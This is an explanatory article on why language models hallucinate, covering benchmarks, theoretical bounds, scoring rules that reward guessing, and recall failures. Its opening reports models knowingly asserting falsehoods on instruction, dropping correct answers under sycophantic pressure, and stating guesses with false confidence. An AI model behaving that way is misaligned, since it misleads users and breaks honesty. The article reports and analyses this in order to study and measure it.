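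A lie differs from a hallucination because the model has the right information and states something else. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged them fairly harmless. Sycophancy, or flattering the user, can also make a model abandon a right answer, for example when the user insists on a wrong one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, lists hallucination and sycophancy separately. One way to tell a lie or a sycophantic answer from a hallucination is to ask the question again without the instruction or the pressure. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the right information.

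Hallucination is harder to distinguish from dishonesty when a model hides its doubt. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model didn't know the answer was false, so this was not a lie in the ordinary sense, but it misrepresented how sure the model was. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "expressing appropriate uncertainty" as part of what Anthropic means by honesty. By that standard, a confident guess is a failure of honesty even if it turns out to be right.

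### Different causes of the same wrong answer

A model can give the same wrong answer in different situations. Suppose it says that a little-known engineer was born in Leeds. She may have been born in Hull, but the model never learned this because her birthplace was missing from the training text or appeared only once. Or the model may have learned it and can complete "She was born in" from her biography, but does not recall the fact when asked directly. Or the engineer may not exist, in which case the question has no answer.

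The remedies differ, though. More training text could help with a fact the model never learned, but would not help with one it has stored and cannot recall. If the engineer is fictional, the only good response is to say that there seems to be no such person.

Repeated sampling does not reliably separate these cases, because a model's answers may vary in all of them. Checking whether the fact was in the training text is not reliable either, because a model may not store everything it trains on. *The Map of Misbelief* argues that models have usually trained on all of Wikipedia, so a wrong answer about something it covers is a failure to "recognize or retrieve knowledge". But some of these errors may come from facts that the model never learned. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires a test of storage, such as checking whether the model can complete the fact in its original context.

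### Hard cases

A model that gives varying answers about sotorasib will sometimes give the right one by luck. Farquhar and colleagues would not call this a confabulation, since the answer isn't wrong, and a benchmark would count it as correct. Under the broad definition it is still a hallucination, because the model had no good grounds for choosing that answer over the other. Measured error rates therefore understate how often models make unsupported claims.

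OATML gives the example of a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to look up legal precedents and gets entirely made-up ones. These are hallucinations under any definition that deals with facts. They are also confabulations if the model produces a different case each time, but not if it keeps producing the same one. The same text would be harmless if the lawyer had asked for a fictional case for a training exercise, because nobody would be presenting it as real.

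A wrong answer to a reverse question is a hallucination because it is false. If a model instead says it does not know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it shows the reversal curse without hallucinating. It is less clear whether the wrong answer is also a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of generalisation from that category, and the reversal curse is one. But although the failure is systematic, the name the model gives may still be arbitrary and change from sample to sample.

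The cause is also open to dispute. The model can answer the direct question, which suggests that it learned the fact and failed to recall it. But if models store the two directions separately, as several experiments suggest, the model never stored the reverse direction and so could not recall it.

### Asking about things that do not exist

A researcher can recognise a hallucination without knowing what was in the training text if the question is about something that does not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, used this fact to build a test from 62,411 invented concepts. They made technical terms by swapping words in real ones, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of events and works by joining parts of real names, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They then discarded every candidate that appeared in a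 collection of 3.4 billion documents.

The researchers asked a model whether each concept existed, what it meant, and which date and place were associated with it. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response was an abstention. Abstentions included saying that the concept didn't seem to exist, suggesting a similar real one, or offering a guess labeled as one. The hallucination rate is the percentage of responses that were not abstentions. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with human annotators as well as they agreed with one another.

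Six widely used open models hallucinated in 16.2% of responses on average when asked whether the concept existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows results for a smaller set of about 1,000 invented terms and includes some newer and larger models.

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
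| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Many models that correctly deny that a term exists still explain it when the question takes its existence for granted. Larger and newer models are not consistently better. On the last three of the four questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

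The figures for meaning are probably too high. Jung and Gonen count any information about a non-existent concept as hallucination "by definition", but a reader can work out what some of their terms mean. For example, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could explain "levamisole dermatitis" without ever having seen the phrase. Some of the place questions have a similar weakness, because they ask where a term is commonly used, and "in medicine" would be a sensible reply. The date questions are a better test, since no one can work out from the words of an invented term when it first appeared.

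A low rate can also be misleading, because a model that always abstained would score 0%. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Abstentions can also contain hallucinations. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B responded that there seemed to be no such event, then described a Delta flight supposedly delayed by a derailment in 2017. Of 64 abstentions the researchers checked by hand, 11 contained such false claims.

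The results on invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry probably apply in part to obscure real subjects. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with those on rare real concepts (0.78) but only weakly with those on common ones (0.31). The tests did not allow web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because it finds nothing. It would help less with a rare term that appears on a few pages.

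### How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for the newest models range from a few percent to more than half, mainly because they measure different things. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and allows them to decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of questions correctly. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

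These two figures imply that Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong. But Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, while two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate at 4%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two made-up models on 100 questions.

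| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Made-up model that declines often | 40 | 2 | 58 | 3% | 38 |
| Made-up model that never declines | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 60 |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one, but not how often it lacks the right one. A model that knows little can therefore score well by declining, which is presumably how LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%. If a test does not let models decline, the rate is close to 100% for all of them and therefore uninformative. A test that reports only accuracy gives no credit for declining, which encourages guessing.

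The best net score has risen quickly, from slightly above 0 when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025 to 67 now. A score just above 0 means that a model gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, so the rise to 67 if anything understates the improvement.

According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than the older Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, which left its net score slightly lower. Whether this makes it better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

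Rates are much lower in ordinary use, where most questions are easier. Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. On these prompts, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A response usually makes many claims, so a low error rate per claim can affect a noticeable share of responses.

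The figures for OpenAI's next generation are harder to interpret. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations, and they gave the internal hallucination benchmark as one example. OpenAI also stated in its announcement of the model that each score was the highest at any level of reasoning effort, so a user who picks one setting may not get all of those results.

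## Why training produces confident false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. The prompt allowed the model not to answer, so missing knowledge alone does not explain why it gave a date at all.

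Researchers have looked for the cause in both main stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for example by rewarding answers that graders prefer.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People write many posts like this, so a model that predicts text well should assign them a fairly high probability. But if the model writes one and fills in a person, a place and a day, the post will almost certainly be false.

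They proved this as a theorem for a simplified world. The training documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and each contains at most one factual claim, which is always true. Unlike the answers to sums, the facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work out one from the others. False statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones, and no statement absent from the training documents is much more likely to be true than another.

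Kalai and Vempala proved that the share of false statements in a language model's output is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are tiny for large training sets. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it assigns a certain probability have that probability, on average, in real text. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

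Facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how much it leaves out. If one statement is removed at random from a collection of a million, it is new compared with the rest only if it appeared once. The share of such statements is a good estimate of how often the next statement from the same source will be new. This method goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model has to give new statements about as much probability as they have in real text. Because nearly all the candidates are false and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, most of that probability goes to false statements.

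The errors in the theorem concern facts the model never saw, not facts it saw once and misremembered. A model could memorise every fact it saw once and still hallucinate at the same rate.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the result to questions and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". They derived it from a link between producing valid text and judging whether a given text is valid.

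In the judging task, half of the test items are valid texts from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The two error rates are related by

$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

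where $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the model and real text in the total probability of everything above the threshold.

The proof covers both kinds of misjudgment. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, while the error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error. If the model rejects valid texts, it gives each of them little probability. But if the model is calibrated, the texts below the threshold have the same total probability under the model as in real text, so most of that probability must go to errors.

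Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability of 1/365 is just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as wrong, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

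Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss when one scales the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down together. If the slope is not zero, scaling them in one direction would improve the model's predictions, and training should make that adjustment.

### A worked example

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the link leads to a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

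$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the number of questions those examples answer exactly once, divided by $N$. Suppose the training text gives 100 million answers to questions about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues leave out these small terms and write "at least 20%". With a million examples the bound drops to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is below zero, so it is uninformative.

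The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also constructs a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. The model memorises every answer in the training text. For people whose answers are not in that text, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that reply to the question appears in real text, and otherwise outputs a random date. In the example, its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

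This model shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated language model learns how often writers admit ignorance, which depends on what the writers know. The author of an obituary knows when the person was born, so a language model that imitates obituaries will give a date too, even when it doesn't know the right one.

### Invented citations

Legal briefs are an extreme case, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025). Lawyers would never write in a brief that they don't know the relevant case law. So if a model has no suitable case to cite, a made-up one like "Carson v. Haddonfield, 115 F.3d 64 (8th Cir. 2005)" is closer to a real brief than an admission of ignorance is.

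Next-token training favours inventing a legal citation over admitting ignorance. The model is trained to predict the citations in real briefs, so each training step makes text in the form of a citation more probable where a citation belongs. Because briefs don't contain "I don't know" at those points, training on them doesn't make that answer more probable there.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that telling a model to admit ignorance may not help, because the model may imitate a lawyer who is willing to admit ignorance but happens to know the case. This is a conjecture, and it fits base models better than current assistants, which often decline to answer. They also wrote in 2025 that other kinds of training do not fix hallucinations in practice. Such training has not eliminated hallucinations, but post-training has made some models much more willing to abstain.

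### Limits of the statistical argument

The theorem does not explain why language models invent citations. Most publications appear in many places, such as reference lists and CVs, so few count as facts seen only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent publications, yet models became notorious for doing so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such facts less reliably than a database does.

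The same applies to counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three in ten trials, while R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and found one. The reversal curse seems to be a similar case. The training text determines the answer to a reverse question, so the error comes from the model's failure to learn it rather than from a gap in the text.

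The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but an assistant doesn't need to predict text well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Post-training did reduce GPT-4's calibration, but OpenAI measured this on multiple-choice questions, which test a different kind of calibration from the theorem's.

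Because the assumptions are so far from real training, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is half the slope expected from a calibrated model, but the models also became less calibrated, which the bound allows for.

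Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older transformers on 10,000 synthetic biographies and deliberately made the models overconfident about some of them. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced hallucination in the smallest model, T5-Small, by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%. These results give some support to the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the effect varies too much between models to predict any one model's error rate. A model that favours the repeated biographies may also bring them up too often.

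### How tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the same guess averages $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$ points, so abstaining scores higher.

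In general, if an error costs $L$ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$.

| Cost of an error | Guessing pays above | Average score, 20% chance | Average score, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1 point, o4-mini scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

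Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as grader, and under its guidelines "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods, so a method that reduces errors by making the model abstain more can appear to make it worse.

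This argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how much it contributes to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. GPT-5-mini also shows that a developer can accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues' survey of benchmarks dates from June 2025, and some prominent tests now subtract points for errors, including the one on which Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score.

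### Stating the rules in the question

Some school exams penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in mainstream benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. For example, the model might be told that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. They call this an open rubric.

They argue that tests should state the penalty for wrong answers because no single penalty suits every situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores better under some penalties, and one that guesses more scores better under others. A single model can do well under all of them if the test states the penalty and the model adjusts to it.

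One experiment tested a simple method for reducing hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under an open rubric with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it raised all four scores by 3 to 12 points per 100 questions.

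The method also raised scores slightly when the rubric stated that errors carried no penalty, but the researchers had changed the method for that case. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the second attempt may explain the gain. Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than abstaining every time.

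GPT-5-mini adjusted more clearly in the other direction. When prompted to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so declining those questions had been sensible.

The main objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to follow the stated rule in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves out useful answers such as "I would guess 1982, but check". Automatic graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing however large the penalty for errors.

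Giving models a search engine reduces the number of questions they can't answer, but when the search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Post-training can also cause errors more directly. Its example answers often contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining, and researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to state things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S.

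The researchers first checked which facts the model already knew. For each question, they collected 170 answers using ten different prompts. If none was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when it did best on new questions, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula described the results well:

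$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole set. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores about 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when fine-tuning used only facts the model did not know. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly with its most probable answer, the fine-tuned model scored 95.6% if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A model fine-tuned for 50 passes on facts it had partly known scored 97.5% on the same questions.

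Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, so their results don't show whether the model had acquired a general habit of guessing. Long training on new facts might instead have disrupted old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two studies that suggest more specific explanations. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response imitates the answers paired with unknown facts during fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the model learns a habit of guessing, and suggests that training examples answered with "I don't know" would teach it a better one. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so the model may be applying new facts too widely.

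### Good and bad inferences from the same mechanism

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same ability lets a model make useful inferences and leads it to apply facts too widely. If a model learns that Raul lives in Paris, it can infer that he speaks French, although this appears nowhere in its training text. But if the people in its training data who live in a certain country also happen to program in Java, it may conclude that the next person from there does too.

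Researchers fine-tuned five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on text about invented people. For 20% of the people, the text stated two facts, such as the person's city and language. For the rest, it stated only the first, and the models had to supply the second. The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave each, from 0 (most probable) to 9 (least probable). The expected answer would rank 4.5 on average if the order were random, and 2 if the model had learned only what kind of answer to give.

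For real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. For made-up associations, such as professions with colours, half of the 20 combinations of model and association had an average rank below 1, but three had an average above 2, so the models do not always pick up a false pattern. As few as four examples of each pairing could be enough.

A small calculation shows why a model might do this. Suppose training states that Alice lives in Paris and uses Java, and that Raul lives in Paris. The table below has a row for each person and a column each for "Paris" and "Java", and $x$ is how strongly Raul's name favours "Java":

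$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Huang and colleagues show that in a one-layer transformer with separate output and value matrices, gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm. The same bias lets added sentences about names overcome the reversal curse in a small model. If $x$ is the strength of Raul's link to Java, between 0 and 1, the norm is $\sqrt{5 - 2x + x^2}$, which falls from about 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$. Training therefore favours giving Raul the same link to Java as Alice. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "French" instead of "Java", because it does not depend on whether one fact really follows from the other. A model whose two matrices are merged into one lacks this bias, and it made neither the good inference nor the bad one.

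"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for some of these errors. In the artificial data, the pattern held for every person whose second fact the model saw, so it was reasonable to expect it to continue. The model errs because it gives a coincidence the same weight as a real regularity, whereas a person would know that the country someone lives in doesn't determine their programming language.

### From error rates to components

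Huang and colleagues' account can predict which false answer a model will give, at least in simple data. The other accounts mostly predict how often errors occur, or which kinds of training will increase them. None of them identifies the attention heads or MLP layers that produce a particular false answer in a large model. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this about their own argument, calling the machinery that training builds "anyone's guess". *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory across the field, also describes the internal mechanisms of language models as elusive.

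A model's activations often carry signals of whether its answer is likely to be right, but these accounts also treat not knowing as a simple absence of information. Training text and scoring rules alone cannot explain why such a signal affects a model's answer to one question but not to another.

Kalai and colleagues deliberately leave the model's components out of their statistical argument. They point out that it does not depend on the transformer, or even on predicting one word at a time. The calibrated model in their proof is a lookup table that picks a random date when an entry is missing, and the bound applies to it just as it does to DeepSeek-V3.

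## Facts a model has stored but fails to recall

A neural network can store a fact and fail to recall it, unlike the lookup table in Kalai and colleagues' proof, which either contains a date or doesn't. For example, if a model learned from a text about Oasis that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it may still name a different band when asked who played their first gig there.

### Measuring storage and recall

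Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test that separates facts a model has stored but fails to recall from facts it never stored. The test uses only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose parameters are secret. It covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. The order in which the page mentions the two items in a fact determines whether a question counts as direct or reverse.

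One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers gave each model the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and had it continue. In a second task, they gave it the same passage and then asked for the bassist's name. They also asked it to name the bassist and to name the band without the passage, wording each question two ways.

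Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade $g(q)$ is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. With $E$ for the two encoding tasks and $Q$ for the four questions, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

A recall failure occurs when a model has encoded a fact but fails to answer questions about it correctly. The researchers turned off written reasoning for the encoding tasks so that a model could not work out an answer it had not stored. They asked the four questions both with and without it.

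The standard for knowing a fact is deliberately stricter than the one for encoding it. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but a wrong answer to any of four questions counts as a failure to recall it. A model with recall failures on 30% of facts therefore gets fewer than 30% of the questions wrong. The encoding tasks also supply about 100 words of related text, which may help the model find the answer.

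### What the models stored and recalled

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Recall failures became more common as model size increased, reaching 40% of all facts without reasoning and 33% with it. Part of this rise occurred because the smallest model had encoded only 15% of the facts, so it could fail to recall at most 15%.

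The table shows the share of encoded facts that two of the models knew. Popular facts come from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and rare facts come from the least visited fifth. The last column adds the facts that the model knew only when it could reason first.

| Model and facts or questions | Without reasoning | With the facts that reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
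| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, so its trouble with rare facts was mostly in recall. But even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, which developers probably use heavily in training. A birthday that appears once in an obituary may well be missing from the parameters, so the study does not contradict the statistical argument about facts that appear only once in the training text.

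### Direct and reverse questions

All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5's gap was 9 points, much smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments, where models scored close to zero on reverse questions. The gap is probably smaller because other web pages state many of these facts in the opposite order to Wikipedia.

Reversal also accounts for much of what the larger models did not know. For 40% to 50% of those facts, the models failed only on the reverse questions, and for another 15% to 30% they failed in both directions. For the rest, they failed only on the direct questions, so the order of the text cannot be the whole explanation.

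When the questions came with four options, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. In a summary of the study for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) call the reversal curse "a recall problem." Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions and have difficulty only in recalling it.

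The encoding tasks cannot establish this, because they test storage only in the direct order. The researchers made no reverse version because the passage often contains the answer, frequently as the page title. They checked whether looking only at encoded facts favours direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding tasks. The gap between direct and reverse questions remained when they included all facts, and when they compared questions with the same type of answer.

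Even with those checks, a model might store each direction of a fact separately. Passing the encoding task would then show only that it has stored the fact in the direct direction. The argument that the problem is recall therefore depends on the multiple-choice results.

### Recognising an answer the model cannot produce

As with the invented celebrities, the answer options let a model answer without recalling anything backwards. The reverse question mentions only Paterson and Friends Again, but the options include Love and Money, so the model can start from that band, as it can in the direct question. Even models that could recall facts only in the trained direction might well score the same on both kinds of question.

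Lin and colleagues, whose fine-tuned chat models seemed to answer in this way, also looked for the process inside Llama 2. They multiplied attention weights by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each part of the question affected the final answer. In the middle and later layers, names had considerably more influence than descriptions.

Recognition can also fail when recall succeeds, as it did in the models that had learned the description first. Increasing the passes through the training data from 3 to 20 did not change this. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped only with questions about those people. Multiple-choice accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of storage in either direction.

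GPT-5 chose its options without written reasoning, so any checking in the forward direction must have happened inside the network. This is plausible because the options come after the question, so the vector for each option can draw on everything in the question. But Lin and colleagues' evidence comes from much smaller models, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-5's activations.

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, tested how well forward checking works. To find the child of a parent $p$, they tried each candidate child $c$ in the sentence "$c$'s parent is" and calculated

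$$\kappa(p,c) = \frac{1}{n}\,\log P(p \mid \text{“}c\text{'s parent is”})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the parent's name. For Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the method picks the person whose name makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" the most probable continuation. The researchers averaged the scores of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They compared this with scoring the child's name after "$p$'s child is", corrected for how probable the name is anyway. If a model's probabilities were consistent, the two methods would rank the candidates identically, because

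$$\frac{P(c \mid p)}{P(c)} = \frac{P(p \mid c)}{P(p)}$$

and $P(p)$ is the same for every candidate. In practice, forward scoring picked the right child from 64 names for 87.9% of 512 parents, and the corrected reverse scoring for 73.4%. When the wrong names resembled the right one, the figures were 71.3% and 55.9%. The same models rarely named a true child when they had to complete the reverse sentence themselves.

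Models can identify an answer they almost never produce, though they do so more accurately in the direction they can already answer. The reverse scores are still far above the 1.6% expected from guessing. Shared surnames may explain part of this, and some of the training text may have put the parent first. Forward scoring still did better when parent and child had different surnames. But for facts about a famous parent with an obscure child, sentences that began with the parent worked better. Seo and Lim suggest that text about a famous person more often starts with that person, although the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

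Eliminating options may help too. In the example Calderon and colleagues give, the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again. One of the four options is Friends Again, which the question rules out.

### Answers that a probe ranks first

Multiple-choice tests offer the model the right answer and see whether it picks it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead trained a linear probe to judge answers from the model's activations. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question, relative to a way of scoring answers, as

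$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

The researchers calculated $K$ with the probe and with scores based on the model's output probabilities. They say the model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe gives a clearly higher $K$ than any of those scores.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability put the right one first in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

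Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best score based on output probabilities. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, none of the samples was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer first when the researchers added it to the list.

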